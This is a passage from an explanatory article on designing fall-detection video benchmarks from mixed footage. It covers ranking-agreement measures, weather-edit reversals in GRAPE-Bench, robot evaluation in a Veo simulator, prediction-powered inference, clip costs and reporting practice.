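|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, YouTube actions | 6.04 | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| HMDB51, mostly film clips | 4.30 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| Mini-SSV2, handling objects | 3.57 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Diving48, competitive dives | 2.40 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| IkeaFA, furniture assembly | 2.06 | 42.1 | 42.7 |
| UAV-Human, filmed from a drone | 2.01 | 32.5 | 35.6 |

Real clips were the better starting point for training on datasets where scenery helps identify the action, and rendered clips were slightly better on datasets where it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues, who reused the rendered clips, point out that these clips break the usual link between an action and its background, which pushes a model to learn from movement. The pattern held for three networks, but with a fourth, TimeSformer, real clips did better by 1.5 points on Diving48, even though scenery helps little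 on that dataset.

These modest gaps depend on further training with real video. When Kim and colleagues instead froze the network after the first stage of training and trained only the last layer on UCF101, accuracy was 69.9% if the first stage had used real clips and 28.0% if it had used rendered ones. The accuracy gap between the same two sets of footage is thus 3 or 42 points, depending on how much of the network is trained afterwards. Anyone who quotes a gap between rendered and real video should say which kind of training produced it.

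The makers of a fall benchmark can calculate this bias for each source. An icy step may be enough to identify footage of a genuine accident, and OmniFall's prompts include wet floors and ice as causes of falls. If a still of a wet floor is enough to predict a fall, a detector can score well without using the movement, but it will fail when someone falls on a dry carpet.

### Training value is not test value

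OmniFall's best-known result concerns training on generated clips, and it doesn't establish that such clips make a good test. A few badly generated landings do little damage in training, because the model can average over thousands of clips. In a test, each of those landings may count as a detector error even if the detector was right to treat it as odd. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about space and time made entirely from generated clips, explicitly does not claim that its scores predict performance on real video.

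The OmniFall results can also be used to assess the generated clips as a test set. The model trained on CMDFall had a fall F1 of 40.9 on the generated clips and 52.3 on genuine accidents. The model trained on all staged datasets had 55.1 and 61.2, respectively. Both models scored lower on the generated clips, but their ranking was the same.

The lower F1 scores on generated clips may reflect how rare falls are in them, rather than generated falls being harder to detect. F1 drops when falls are rarer because false alarms then make up a larger share of detections. Going by the published figures, falls are about 11% of the labelled segments in the generated clips and about 23% in the genuine ones. On genuine accidents, the CMDFall model caught 51.1% of falls and raised a false alarm on 13.1% of other segments. With the same rates and only 11% falls, its F1 would be about 40, which is almost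 what it scored on the generated clips. Benchmark makers who compare sources should therefore report the share of falls caught and the false alarm rate, or give every source the same share of falls.

Two models have an even chance of being ranked in the right order by luck. For the fallen state, the order reversed. Of the two versions trained on all staged datasets, one led by 32.2 to 28.2 on the generated clips but trailed by 39.4 to 42.6 on the genuine accidents. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the agreement on falls also rests on just one pair of models.

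## Testing whether model rankings hold on real footage

To show whether detectors rank in the same order on generated clips as on footage of real accidents, researchers need to test more models than the few versions of one detector used in OmniFall. Ideally, they would also have the same scenes in both kinds of footage. The benchmark's makers also have to decide what they want it to predict.

Suppose benchmark makers edit daylight clips of falls to look like night. Detector A catches 82% of the falls in the edited clips and detector B catches 74%. When the makers instead put furniture in front of the person, both detectors miss more falls than in the clips edited to look like night. The makers could claim that A will catch 82% of falls in real bedrooms at night, that A is better than B at night, or that blocked views cause more trouble than darkness.

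These claims are about the absolute score, the order of the models and the order of the factors, and any of them can be true while the others are false. If both detectors' detection rates are 15 percentage points lower in real bedrooms, the 82% figure is badly wrong, but A is still the one to buy. A care home choosing between two products needs only the order of the models. A manager deciding how many staff to keep on at night needs the absolute score, and an engineer deciding what to fix next needs the order of the factors.

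### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation. The makers rank n models on the edited clips, rank them again on real ones, and take the difference d between each model's two ranks:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. (Tied models need a small correction.)

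A swap between two nearly equal models lowers the Spearman correlation as much as a swap between two very different ones. Robotics researchers therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each model, they find all the other models that the test puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real score, g. If no model is on the wrong side, g is 0. The measure is the average of these differences:

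MMRV = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

With scores written as fractions, MMRV runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

The figures in this worked example come from GRAPE-Bench, in which He and colleagues tested 23 open models on driving clips with added rain and on other clips filmed in real rain. I picked the five models in this table to illustrate the arithmetic, so they aren't a fair sample. Accuracy and g are in percentage points.

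| Model | Added rain | Real rain | Ranks | d² | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 78.6 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.8 | 69.6 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.0 | 69.5 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 65.2 | 77.0 | 4 and 2 | 4 | 7.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

The d² column adds up to 6, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The g column adds up to 22.4 points, and a fifth of that is about 4.5 points, so MMRV is about 0.045.

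All the disagreement comes from Cosmos-Reason2, which overtakes two models in real rain. If it had scored 69.7 there instead of 77.0, it would still have come second and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.70. But MMRV would drop to 0.001, because the models that changed places would have almost the same score.

Spearman correlation and MMRV can each mislead when used alone. A random shuffle of five models gives a Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 about 12% of the time, so 0.70 from five models is weak evidence. MMRV is always small when the models' real scores are close together. If five models have real scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 and the edited clips rank them in reverse order, the Spearman correlation is −1 but MMRV is 0.032. Benchmark makers should report both measures, along with the number of models and the range of their real scores.

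For all 23 models in rain, the Spearman correlation is about 0.81 and MMRV about 0.064. In 46 of the 253 possible pairs, the model that did better in added rain did worse in real rain. Using results in added rain to choose the better model from a random pair would therefore be right about four times in five.

### Weather, scenes or questions

The most consistent reversal in GRAPE-Bench is between Google's Gemma 4-31B and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-32B. Gemma leads by 3.4 to 7.0 points under every added condition and trails by 5.2 to 7.4 points under every real one.

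| Condition | Gemma, added | Cosmos, added | Gemma, real | Cosmos, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 68.8 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Night | 74.7 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 73.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 87.3 |

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. He and colleagues asked questions at three levels of difficulty, and it appears at all three in all four conditions. InternVL3.5-38B also beats Cosmos-Reason2-32B in every added condition and loses to it in every real one.

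The clips with added weather differ from the real ones in several other ways, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the added weather is a poor copy of real weather. The edited clips come from a collection of road accidents, while the real ones come from other driving collections. Software wrote and checked almost all the questions for the edited clips, while people wrote or revised those for the real clips. He and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes and questions differ and attribute the reversal to a broader shift between the two sets.

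The number of frames may also matter. Gemma received at most 32 frames from each clip, while Cosmos received two frames a second, or 60 from a 30-second clip. If the real clips tend to be longer than the accident clips, Cosmos would gain an advantage unrelated to weather.

He and colleagues also published how much accuracy each model lost when they added the weather, so readers can calculate its score on the untouched clips. Gemma already led Cosmos on those clips, by 78.0 to 75.1 on the ones that later received rain and by between two and four points on the ones for the other conditions. So roughly half of Gemma's lead in added weather, or more, was already present in the untouched clips.

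The comparison lacks real clear-weather clips from the same collections as the real rain, with the same kind of questions. If Cosmos also led by seven points on those clips, the scenes, questions or frames would explain the reversal, and the added rain might still be a good copy of real rain. If the two models were level in clear weather, real rain would be the more likely cause. Comparisons of edited and real conditions should include this control, which is often easy to add because driving collections usually contain plenty of clear days.

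Model rankings can change with the questions, even when the footage stays the same. In all four added conditions, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat Qwen3.6-27B on the easiest questions and lost to it on both harder levels. Similarly, one fall detector might be better at noticing the fall itself, and another at noticing a person who stays down.

GRAPE-Bench also shows that an added condition may reveal little about absolute scores or the order of factors. This table gives the average accuracy of the 23 models.

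| Condition | Added | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 61.4 | 69.4 |
| Night | 65.7 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 63.6 | 80.5 |

Models scored 17 points lower in added fog than in real fog. Added fog was slightly harder than added night, while real fog was by far the easiest of the four real conditions. We can't tell from this whether the models cope well with real fog, because the real clips have no clear versions for comparison. The fog may have been thin or the questions easy, and He and colleagues counted haze as fog. They also warn against reading too much into the order of the added conditions, because they applied each one to different clips and at only one strength.

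### When developers train on the edits

A ranking based on edited clips can stop holding on real footage once developers train their models on the same kind of edited clips. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about edited clips. With moderate settings, one pass through the questions raised its accuracy on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three runs, so training on edited clips can help with real weather.

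Harder training reversed the gain on real clips. When He and colleagues used a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, and increased the training from half a pass to two passes, accuracy on held-out edited clips rose from 85.7% to 87.4%. But accuracy on real clips fell from 77.8% to 75.0%, lower than without any training. A version trained for two passes at a thirtieth of that learning rate scored 87.3% on the edited clips and 81.8% on the real ones.

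These two versions are nearly tied on edited clips but almost seven points apart on real ones. Part of that gap may arise because the edited clips include everyday scenes while the real ones show only driving. Still, an edited benchmark that correctly ranks models not trained on similar edits may misrank models that were. The benchmark's makers should ask developers whether they trained on such edits and, if so, compare the rankings with those on real footage again.

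### The older dispute over photographs

Researchers debated this question for photographs before they did for video. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Because better classifiers tend to do better on everything, the researchers checked whether each one did better on unusual photographs than its score on ordinary ones would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between collections of photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) that some gains do carry over. Methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with naturally blurry photographs, but not with pictures of shopfronts from other countries. Both findings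 can be right if an artificial change predicts its natural counterpart but not other natural changes. By that reasoning, a fall-detection benchmark with added blur might predict how well detectors cope with a badly focused camera, but not with an unfamiliar care home.

### High correlations and near ties

Results on SYNCR, the benchmark of questions about several rendered clips at once, seem more encouraging. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran 17 open models on it and on two parts of MVU-Eval, which has questions that each cover several real videos. The Spearman correlation between SYNCR and MVU-Eval scores was 0.86 for questions about time and 0.92 for questions that compare videos.

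Correlations this high could arise even if the rendered and real clips measure different skills. Children aged six to sixteen would rank in much the same order on a spelling test and an arithmetic test, because older children are better at both. Model size plays a similar role here, since the 17 models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When Ghazanfari and colleagues allowed for size, the correlations fell only to 0.78 and 0.87. But models also differ in how well their developers trained them, and Ghazanfari and colleagues accept that general skill at understanding video could produce the whole pattern.

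The agreement also comes largely from separating weak models from strong ones. Eight of the 17 models averaged 27% or less on SYNCR, where guessing would give about 24%. The last row of this table uses the published scores and covers only the six models that scored above 30%.

| Models compared | Questions about time | Questions that compare videos |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All 17, allowing for size | 0.78 | 0.87 |
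| The best six on SYNCR | 0.52 | 0.23 |

SYNCR is a much less reliable guide for choosing between good models, which is the choice people usually face. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, came second of the 17 models on SYNCR but tied for eighth on the real-video questions about time. Correlations nearly always fall when the models are more alike, though, and six models are too few for a precise figure.

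A benchmark can also rank two models correctly but miss most of the difference between them. In *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026), AI models watch a short video of moving objects and write a program that recreates the scene in three dimensions. A separate AI model then answers questions about each recreated video, such as whether the right objects touch. On 100 scenes from physics simulators, the recreations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.90 and those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88. On 100 real videos, they scored 0.85 and 0.78.

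The two models look tied on the simulated scenes alone. One explanation is that both scored close to the maximum of 1 on those scenes, which left little room for a difference to show. Another is that the real videos show different events, so they may require different skills. Shen and colleagues ran each model only once per scene, so the exact size of the change is also uncertain.

Most models in *4DCodeBench* did worse on real videos than on simulated ones, but most models in GRAPE-Bench did better in real weather than in artificially added weather. So no general rule converts a score on artificial footage into a score on real footage.

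### Editing a scene and then building it

The strongest test of whether edited scenes predict real results comes from robotics, because researchers rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests versions of a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The policies controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl.

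For the artificial version of the test, the team trained the video generator Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. Given a starting picture and the robot's planned movements, it generated what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy used these frames to choose its next movements, and the generator showed the result. This continued for eight seconds. A person watched the video and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

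Choromanski and colleagues first compared eight versions of the policy in ordinary scenes, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The generated trials ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their real success rates.

They then used an image editor to change one thing in a scene: they put a coloured cloth in the background, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or added an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The editor changed only the view from the overhead camera, and another model generated the other three views to match. They then recreated the edited scenes as closely as possible with real cloths, toys and objects, and ran five versions of the policy on the real robot. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

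For the best version of the policy, the generated trials predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials largely confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. A perfect order would give an MMRV of 0, so the generated trials must have tied or misplaced at least two factors whose real success rates differed by at least six points.

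The 0.86 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It can be high even when the predictions are far off. If a simulator predicts success rates of 20%, 35% and 50% for three policies whose real rates are 40%, 60% and 80%, the Pearson correlation is a perfect 1.00. A high correlation also means little with so few points. If the 0.86 rests on the four factors alone, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as high about 7% of the time.

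The generated trials also ranked the five versions of the policy well when the change was a cloth or a toy. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict. A fall benchmark would have the same problem if a perturbation were so severe that every detector missed nearly every fall.

Some individual failures in the generated video also occurred on the real robot. In one generated trial, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. When the team recreated the scene with props, the real robot did the same.

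This evidence is much easier to interpret than the reversal in GRAPE-Bench, because the scene, task and policy were nearly the same in the artificial and real tests. But it comes from only one kind of robot, one family of policies and eight-second trials. A robot also changes what its cameras see by moving, whereas a fall detector has no effect on its video, so errors in generated video may affect the two differently.

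### Too many failures or too many successes

The low success rates in the Veo study may come from the generator's mistakes. Choromanski and colleagues report that it simulated contact between the robot and small objects poorly, and that in one clip an object appeared from nowhere. If the banana vanishes from the gripper halfway to the bowl, the judge records a failure that the real robot would not have had.

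Researchers who build newer robot simulators worry more about the opposite error. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that training recordings show mostly successful demonstrations, with few missed grasps or dropped objects. A generator trained on them may show an object rising with a gripper that never took hold of it. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*.

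Li, Li and colleagues altered the robot's movements in 160 test cases and had people check the generated videos for implausible contact. They found it in 48.1% of videos from the first version of the team's own model, and in 6.3% after further training that penalised such mistakes. These percentages don't measure how much the errors raise a robot's predicted success rate.

Such errors can spoil a ranking if they favour some models over others. Suppose robot X succeeds 80% of the time in reality and robot Y 50%. If the simulator turns half of all failures into successes, it predicts 90% and 75%, which are too high but in the right order. Now suppose that all of X's failures are dropped objects and all of Y's are missed grasps. If the simulator turns 20% of the drops and 80% of the missed grasps into successes, it predicts 84% for X and 90% for Y, ranking the worse robot first.

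A fall benchmark could have a similar problem. A generator trained on many videos of people falling and few of people catching themselves might produce a fall when asked for a stumble. Even if the clips are labeled correctly, the benchmark would then have too few near misses, and detectors that raise an alarm whenever someone stumbles would score too high.

Realistic pictures do not prevent such errors. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models as stand-ins for real robot trials, using 324,000 short generated segments that together formed longer trials. How well a model worked as a stand-in depended more on whether its video kept following the robot's actions over a long trial than on how photorealistic its frames were.

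Their rating scale for generated trials is worth copying because it ranks a correct outcome above a realistic appearance. A trial scores 3 if it ends as the real one did and looks right, 2 if it ends correctly but has visible faults, 1 if it looks convincing but ends wrongly, and 0 if it ends wrongly and has visible faults.

### Running the test for fall detectors

The makers of a fall benchmark can adapt the Veo design without a robot. They can reuse the footage for comparing errors clip by clip, which consists of falls filmed in daylight, copies edited to look like night, and the same falls filmed again in the dark. They run every detector on both night versions and compare the two rankings. The daylight clips provide the clear-weather control that GRAPE-Bench lacks, because they show whether the detectors already ranked in the same order in daylight.

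The test may need more clips than its makers expect. Suppose two detectors have true detection rates of 80% and 78% for falls at night, and their errors are independent. A test with 100 falls would rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. The risk is about 27% with 300 falls and still about 11% with 1,200. In practice, the risk is reduced because detectors tend to miss the same falls, but it increases when a few performers supply many of the falls, since repeated falls by the same person provide less information.

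As with the Fréchet distance, the makers can split the real clips in half to learn how much agreement to expect. Here they put different performers in each half and rank the detectors on both. If the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85, an edited set of the same size that reaches 0.80 does nearly as well as real footage could.

The result can depend on which detectors are tested. The five sizes of Qwen3.5 in GRAPE-Bench rank in the same order in added rain as in real rain, so a test with only those models would give a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and miss the reversals between families. The makers should include detectors of different designs. They should also include several with similar accuracy, because buyers will need help choosing between those.

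The test can't cover falls that nobody should stage, such as a toddler's fall down the stairs, unless the benchmark's makers find enough footage of real ones. They can run it on falls that adults can safely act out, but they then have to assume that if a generator's videos produce the correct ranking of detectors for those falls, they also do so for the dangerous ones.

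## Choosing a mix of footage and reporting it

No single kind of footage can supply a whole fall benchmark, so its makers have to choose a source for each factor. They should first write down the claim they want to support, such as "detector A catches more falls than detector B in care-home bedrooms at night", because it determines which real footage their clips have to represent.

### A source for each factor

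| Factor | Source | Main reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Staged, with synchronised cameras | Every view shows the same fall | None needed |
| Bulky clothes, walking frames | Staged | They change how people fall | A second take |
| Darkness | Staged for a sample, edited or generated for the rest | Artificial night may lack infrared and sensor noise | The same falls filmed in the dark |
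| Compression, lost frames | Edited with filters | Exact and almost free | A few clips from cheap cameras |
| Colour of walls or clothes | Edited with a generative model | The fall stays the same | An empty edit |
| Skin tone, build, apparent age | Rendered | The same fall in different bodies | A varied cast |
| Children's falls, falls on stairs | Generated or rendered | Nobody gets hurt | Found footage, if any exists |
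| Unplanned falls | Found | Acting changes the fall | None needed |
| Days without a fall | Found, in volunteers' homes | Clips can't give a daily rate of false alarms | None needed |

Filming is worth the effort when a factor changes how the performer moves or how the camera works. For example, a long nightdress can catch someone's foot, and darkness changes how a home camera records. New wallpaper affects neither, so it can be edited in without asking the performer to fall again.

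A performer can't repeat the same fall with a different skin tone, build or age, so rendering is the best source of matched pairs for these traits. But if a rendered 80-year-old falls with a 25-year-old's recorded movements, the clip only tests whether appearance affects the detector. To learn whether the detector works for older people, the benchmark's makers also need footage of older people falling.

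Performers should act out only falls that a healthy adult can do safely onto a mat. Benchmark makers have to render or generate a clip of a child falling down the stairs. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), reports that in robotics, physics engines take a lot of preparation and simulate soft objects poorly, while video generators often fail to follow instructions and sometimes show impossible events. A clothed body tumbling downstairs is hard to produce with either method.

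Researchers can sometimes confirm a result from a dangerous generated scene by rebuilding the scene with props. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes a generated trial in which a robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The robot behaved the same way when the team rebuilt the scene with props. Researchers could test a few staircase falls like this with a life-sized dummy, although it wouldn't put out its hands as a person might.

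Adding a few genuine falls to staged and generated training clips can greatly improve fall detection. When Schneider and colleagues added about a tenth of their 818 accident videos, fall F1 on other accidents rose from 65.6 to 76.0. They warn that accident videos from the web show too many spectacular falls, such as those from heights or during sport. Stumbles beside the bed matter more in a care home, so the benchmark's makers should score ordinary indoor falls separately.

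Recordings of ordinary days need to be long. If a detector raises no false alarm in T days, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/T a day. Junca and Junca's general-purpose model raised none in 76 hours, so its true rate could still be almost one a day. Ruling out more than one a week would take 21 days without a false alarm.

### What the clips cost

Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, compared the cost of finding clips with the cost of generating them. To find YouTube videos of emotional social scenes, they had language models read titles and descriptions before anyone downloaded a video. They assumed a person would then spend three minutes checking each remaining video, at $8 an hour. Finding a relevant video cost less than $1 even with the most expensive language model. Generating 298 five-second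 clips with Seedance 2.0 would cost $253.45, or about $0.85 each if every clip were usable.

Neither price includes the cost of labelling a fall frame by frame or trying to contact the people shown. Searching by title may also over-represent some kinds of falls, because a video titled "epic fail" is easier to find than one of an old man stumbling in his kitchen.

Prices for generated clips vary widely. *TasteRoute* (2026) lists LongCat Video Distilled at $0.01 a second and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 at $0.14. One service quoted in *Measured from the feed* (2026) charges between $0.072 and $1.50 for a clip of five to eight seconds. Running open models can be cheaper. For *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing between video generators, researchers made 64,109 clips in 2,580 hours of processor time at $1.50 an hour, or about 6 cents a clip.

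With cheap generators, people's time costs more than the video. A three-minute review at $8 an hour adds $0.40 to the cost of each clip. If 73% of clips are usable, as in the earlier example with three requested factors, each usable Seedance clip costs about $1.71.

For staged clips, hours are a better guide than prices. The shorter shooting plan takes 64 hours for 960 takes, and the makers must also pay for performers, rooms and consent forms. With rendering, most of the time goes into preparing scenes and objects.

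Found and generated clips are both cheap enough that price should hardly affect the choice between them. Filming real clips to check whether the artificial ones can be trusted costs more.

### Correcting a large synthetic set with a small real one

Benchmark makers can use an anchor set of real clips to correct the score from a much larger set of synthetic clips (edited, rendered or generated). Suppose they write 2,100 scenarios for falls in bedrooms at night, all safe to act out. They generate a clip of each scenario, then film 100 of the scenarios, chosen at random.

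A detector gets 73 of the 100 filmed clips right and 68 of their generated counterparts, so it does five points better on real footage. On the other 2,000 generated clips it scores 65%. Adding the five points gives an estimate of 70% for real footage:

estimate = mean score on the N synthetic clips + mean of (real score − synthetic score) on the n pairs

The estimate is lower than the 73% from the filmed clips alone because the formula corrects for the difficulty of those 100 scenarios. They were probably a little easier than average, since the detector scored 68% on their generated versions but 65% on the rest.

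This method is called prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace the name to a 2023 paper on combining a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. They add that survey statisticians already had nearly the same formula, called the "difference estimator".

To see how precise the estimate is, the makers add two variances, each divided by its own sample size:

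variance of the estimate = V(synthetic)/N + V(real − synthetic)/n

A clip scores 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, so V(synthetic) is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Within a pair, the difference is 1, 0 or −1. If the two outcomes disagree 10% of the time, the variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The variance of the estimate is then 0.2275/2,000 + 0.0975/100, or about 0.00109. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.3 percentage points.

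With only the 100 real clips and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error would be 4.6 points. Reducing it to 3.3 points with real footage alone would take about 193 real clips, so the generated clips replace about 93 real ones. Generating and reviewing all 2,100 costs $2,625, at $1.25 each. This is cheaper than filming if each additional independent real clip costs more than about $28, or about $39 if only 73% of the generated clips are usable. The makers can reuse the same clips for every detector, but they must calculate the correction separately for each.

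Another 100 pairs would reduce the standard error from 3.3 to 2.5 points, whereas more generated clips would reduce it to 3.1 at best.

### When the correction does harm

If the two outcomes differ in 25% of pairs, the standard error rises to 5.1 points. The makers would then do better to ignore the generated clips, because the differences within pairs vary more than the real scores do. In this example, the correction stops helping when the outcomes differ in about 20% of pairs.

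A weight, w, can prevent the loss. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this version, which for an average score comes to:

weighted estimate = mean real score on the pairs + w × (mean synthetic score on the N clips − mean synthetic score on the pairs)

A weight w of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the synthetic clips. The best weight is C/(V(synthetic) × (1 + n/N)), where C is the covariance of the real and synthetic scores within pairs, which measures how much they rise and fall together. With 25% disagreement, C is 0.095 and w is about 0.4, so the estimate becomes 73 + 0.4 × (65 − 68) = 71.8%.

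| Pairs that disagree | Standard error, full correction | Worth in real clips | Standard error, best weight | Worth in real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 193 | 3.0 | 236 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 101 | 3.9 | 140 |
| 25% | 5.1 | 81 | 4.1 | 122 |

The last two columns assume that the makers know the best weight. In practice they have to estimate it from the pairs, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that with few pairs, even the weighted version can be worse than real data alone. For data that follow a bell curve, weighting helps only if the correlation between real and synthetic scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.10 with 100 pairs and 0.35 with ten. Right-or-wrong scores don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide for fall detectors.

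Weighting can't correct for pairs that don't represent the target footage. Choosing the 100 scenarios at random makes them representative only of the 2,100 on the list. If healthy adults acted out all 100, the 70% is an estimate of the detection rate for healthy adults acting, and the makers can't present it as the rate for frail residents. Dropping scenarios that the generator can't handle causes a similar problem, because it changes the list.

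The makers also need a separate set of pairs for adjusting their prompts. Song and colleagues warn that using the same data to build a predictor and to correct it gives margins of error that are too narrow. If the makers adjust their prompts until a detector scores equally on both halves of the 100 pairs, they can no longer use those pairs to measure how far off the other 2,000 clips are. If a few performers supply all the real falls, the margin of error also has to allow for that.

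### How much the method saved in robotics

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from one photograph. The robot handled the real objects on a table and their copies in a physics simulator. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

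The evaluation of the first robot policy combined 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation with 700 more tested only in simulation. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Adding the simulated results narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average real score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16, and saved over 25% of the real trials that would have been needed to get the same width without simulation. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

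These savings are smaller than the simple variance formula would predict. For the first policy, the differences within pairs had only about half the variance of the real scores (0.054 against 0.104). But Badithela and colleagues used a more cautious interval, which stays valid with few trials but is somewhat less precise.

Badithela and colleagues also tested the second policy from only three easier starting positions, where the robot averaged 0.98 on real objects, and the method saved nothing. There were so few failures that the simulator had almost nothing to predict, and the correlation was about −0.05. Synthetic clips would add just as little to a fall benchmark on which detectors are nearly always right.

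They also reduced the noise in the simulated scores. For the first policy, they averaged 100 simulated trials for every five real ones, moving the object slightly each time. The makers of a fall benchmark could likewise generate several versions of each filmed scenario and average the detector's results across them.

The published averages suggest that the real objects and the extra simulated ones may not represent the same population. In the test that saved just over 20%, the second policy averaged 0.825 on real objects and 0.820 on their simulated copies, but 0.772 on the extra simulated objects. The correction therefore lowers the estimate of real performance to about 0.78. The extra objects came from a different collection and may have been harder to grasp, although the gap could also be chance. Benchmark makers can avoid this doubt by writing all their scenarios first and then choosing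 at random which ones to film.

### What to report

Other researchers can judge or repeat a mixed benchmark only if its makers publish the following:

- The source of every clip, with codes for the performer, the scene and, if the clip is edited, the original. Readers need these codes to work out how many independent people and rooms support a score.
- The name, version and settings of each generator or editor, and the date of use, because a company can change a model without renaming it.
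- All prompts, starting images and seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a generator's random noise, so that the same software can produce the same clip again. A commercial service may not allow this, so the makers should also keep the clips themselves.
- The number of clips requested and rejected, broken down by condition and reason. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) published such counts for image generators. Reviewers accepted 271 of 320 pictures of single objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 6 of 400 that called for a particular arrangement of objects. An overall acceptance rate would have hidden this difference.
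- Each model's score on the empty edits, next to its score on the real ones.
- The consent terms, including permitted edits, the end date and how to withdraw, with a version number for each release.
- The results for each source, with the numbers of clips and people.

Benchmark makers should never publish only a pooled score, because the largest source of clips can determine the ranking by itself. In this invented example, detector B scores 15 points higher than detector A on real footage, but A ranks first on the pooled score because fewer than 5% of the clips are real.

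| | 2,000 generated clips | 100 real clips | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70% | 60% | 69.5% |
| Detector B | 68% | 75% | 68.3% |

### When the generator is related to the tested model

Generated clips can favour a model that comes from the same company as the generator, or that was trained on the same footage or on the generator's output.

In OmniFall, Schneider and colleagues trained one detector on clips from the video generator Wan 2.2 and another on staged footage, then tested both on new Wan 2.2 clips and on genuine accidents. In detecting either a fall or a fallen person, the first had an F1 of 81.1 on the generated clips and the second 47.3. On the accidents, they scored 67.9 and 65.7, so the first detector's lead shrank from 34 points to about two. Part of the larger lead probably comes from the prompt template shared by the training and test clips rather than from the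 look of Wan 2.2's video. Whatever the cause, a buyer who saw only the results on generated clips would overestimate the first detector's advantage on real accidents.

Jeong and colleagues found a similar effect in still images. They used three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion as classifiers by adding noise to a picture and picking the caption that best helped the model remove it. Each version did well on pictures it had generated, but the newest lost up to 40 percentage points on some tasks when the pictures came from the older two.

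Language models also do better on tests that they wrote themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and judge the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first, and 0.26 to 0.55 places higher than the other two models ranked it. When an independent measure was used to score the translations instead, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. A video benchmark could similarly combine the biases from writing the test and judging the answers if its makers used one company's models both to generate the clips and to grade the answers.

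In the Veo study, Google DeepMind supplied the generator, the image editor and the robot policies. This matters little for the study's rankings, because all the policies belonged to one family and the team checked them on real robots. It would matter more if someone used the same simulator to compare Google's policies with a competitor's.

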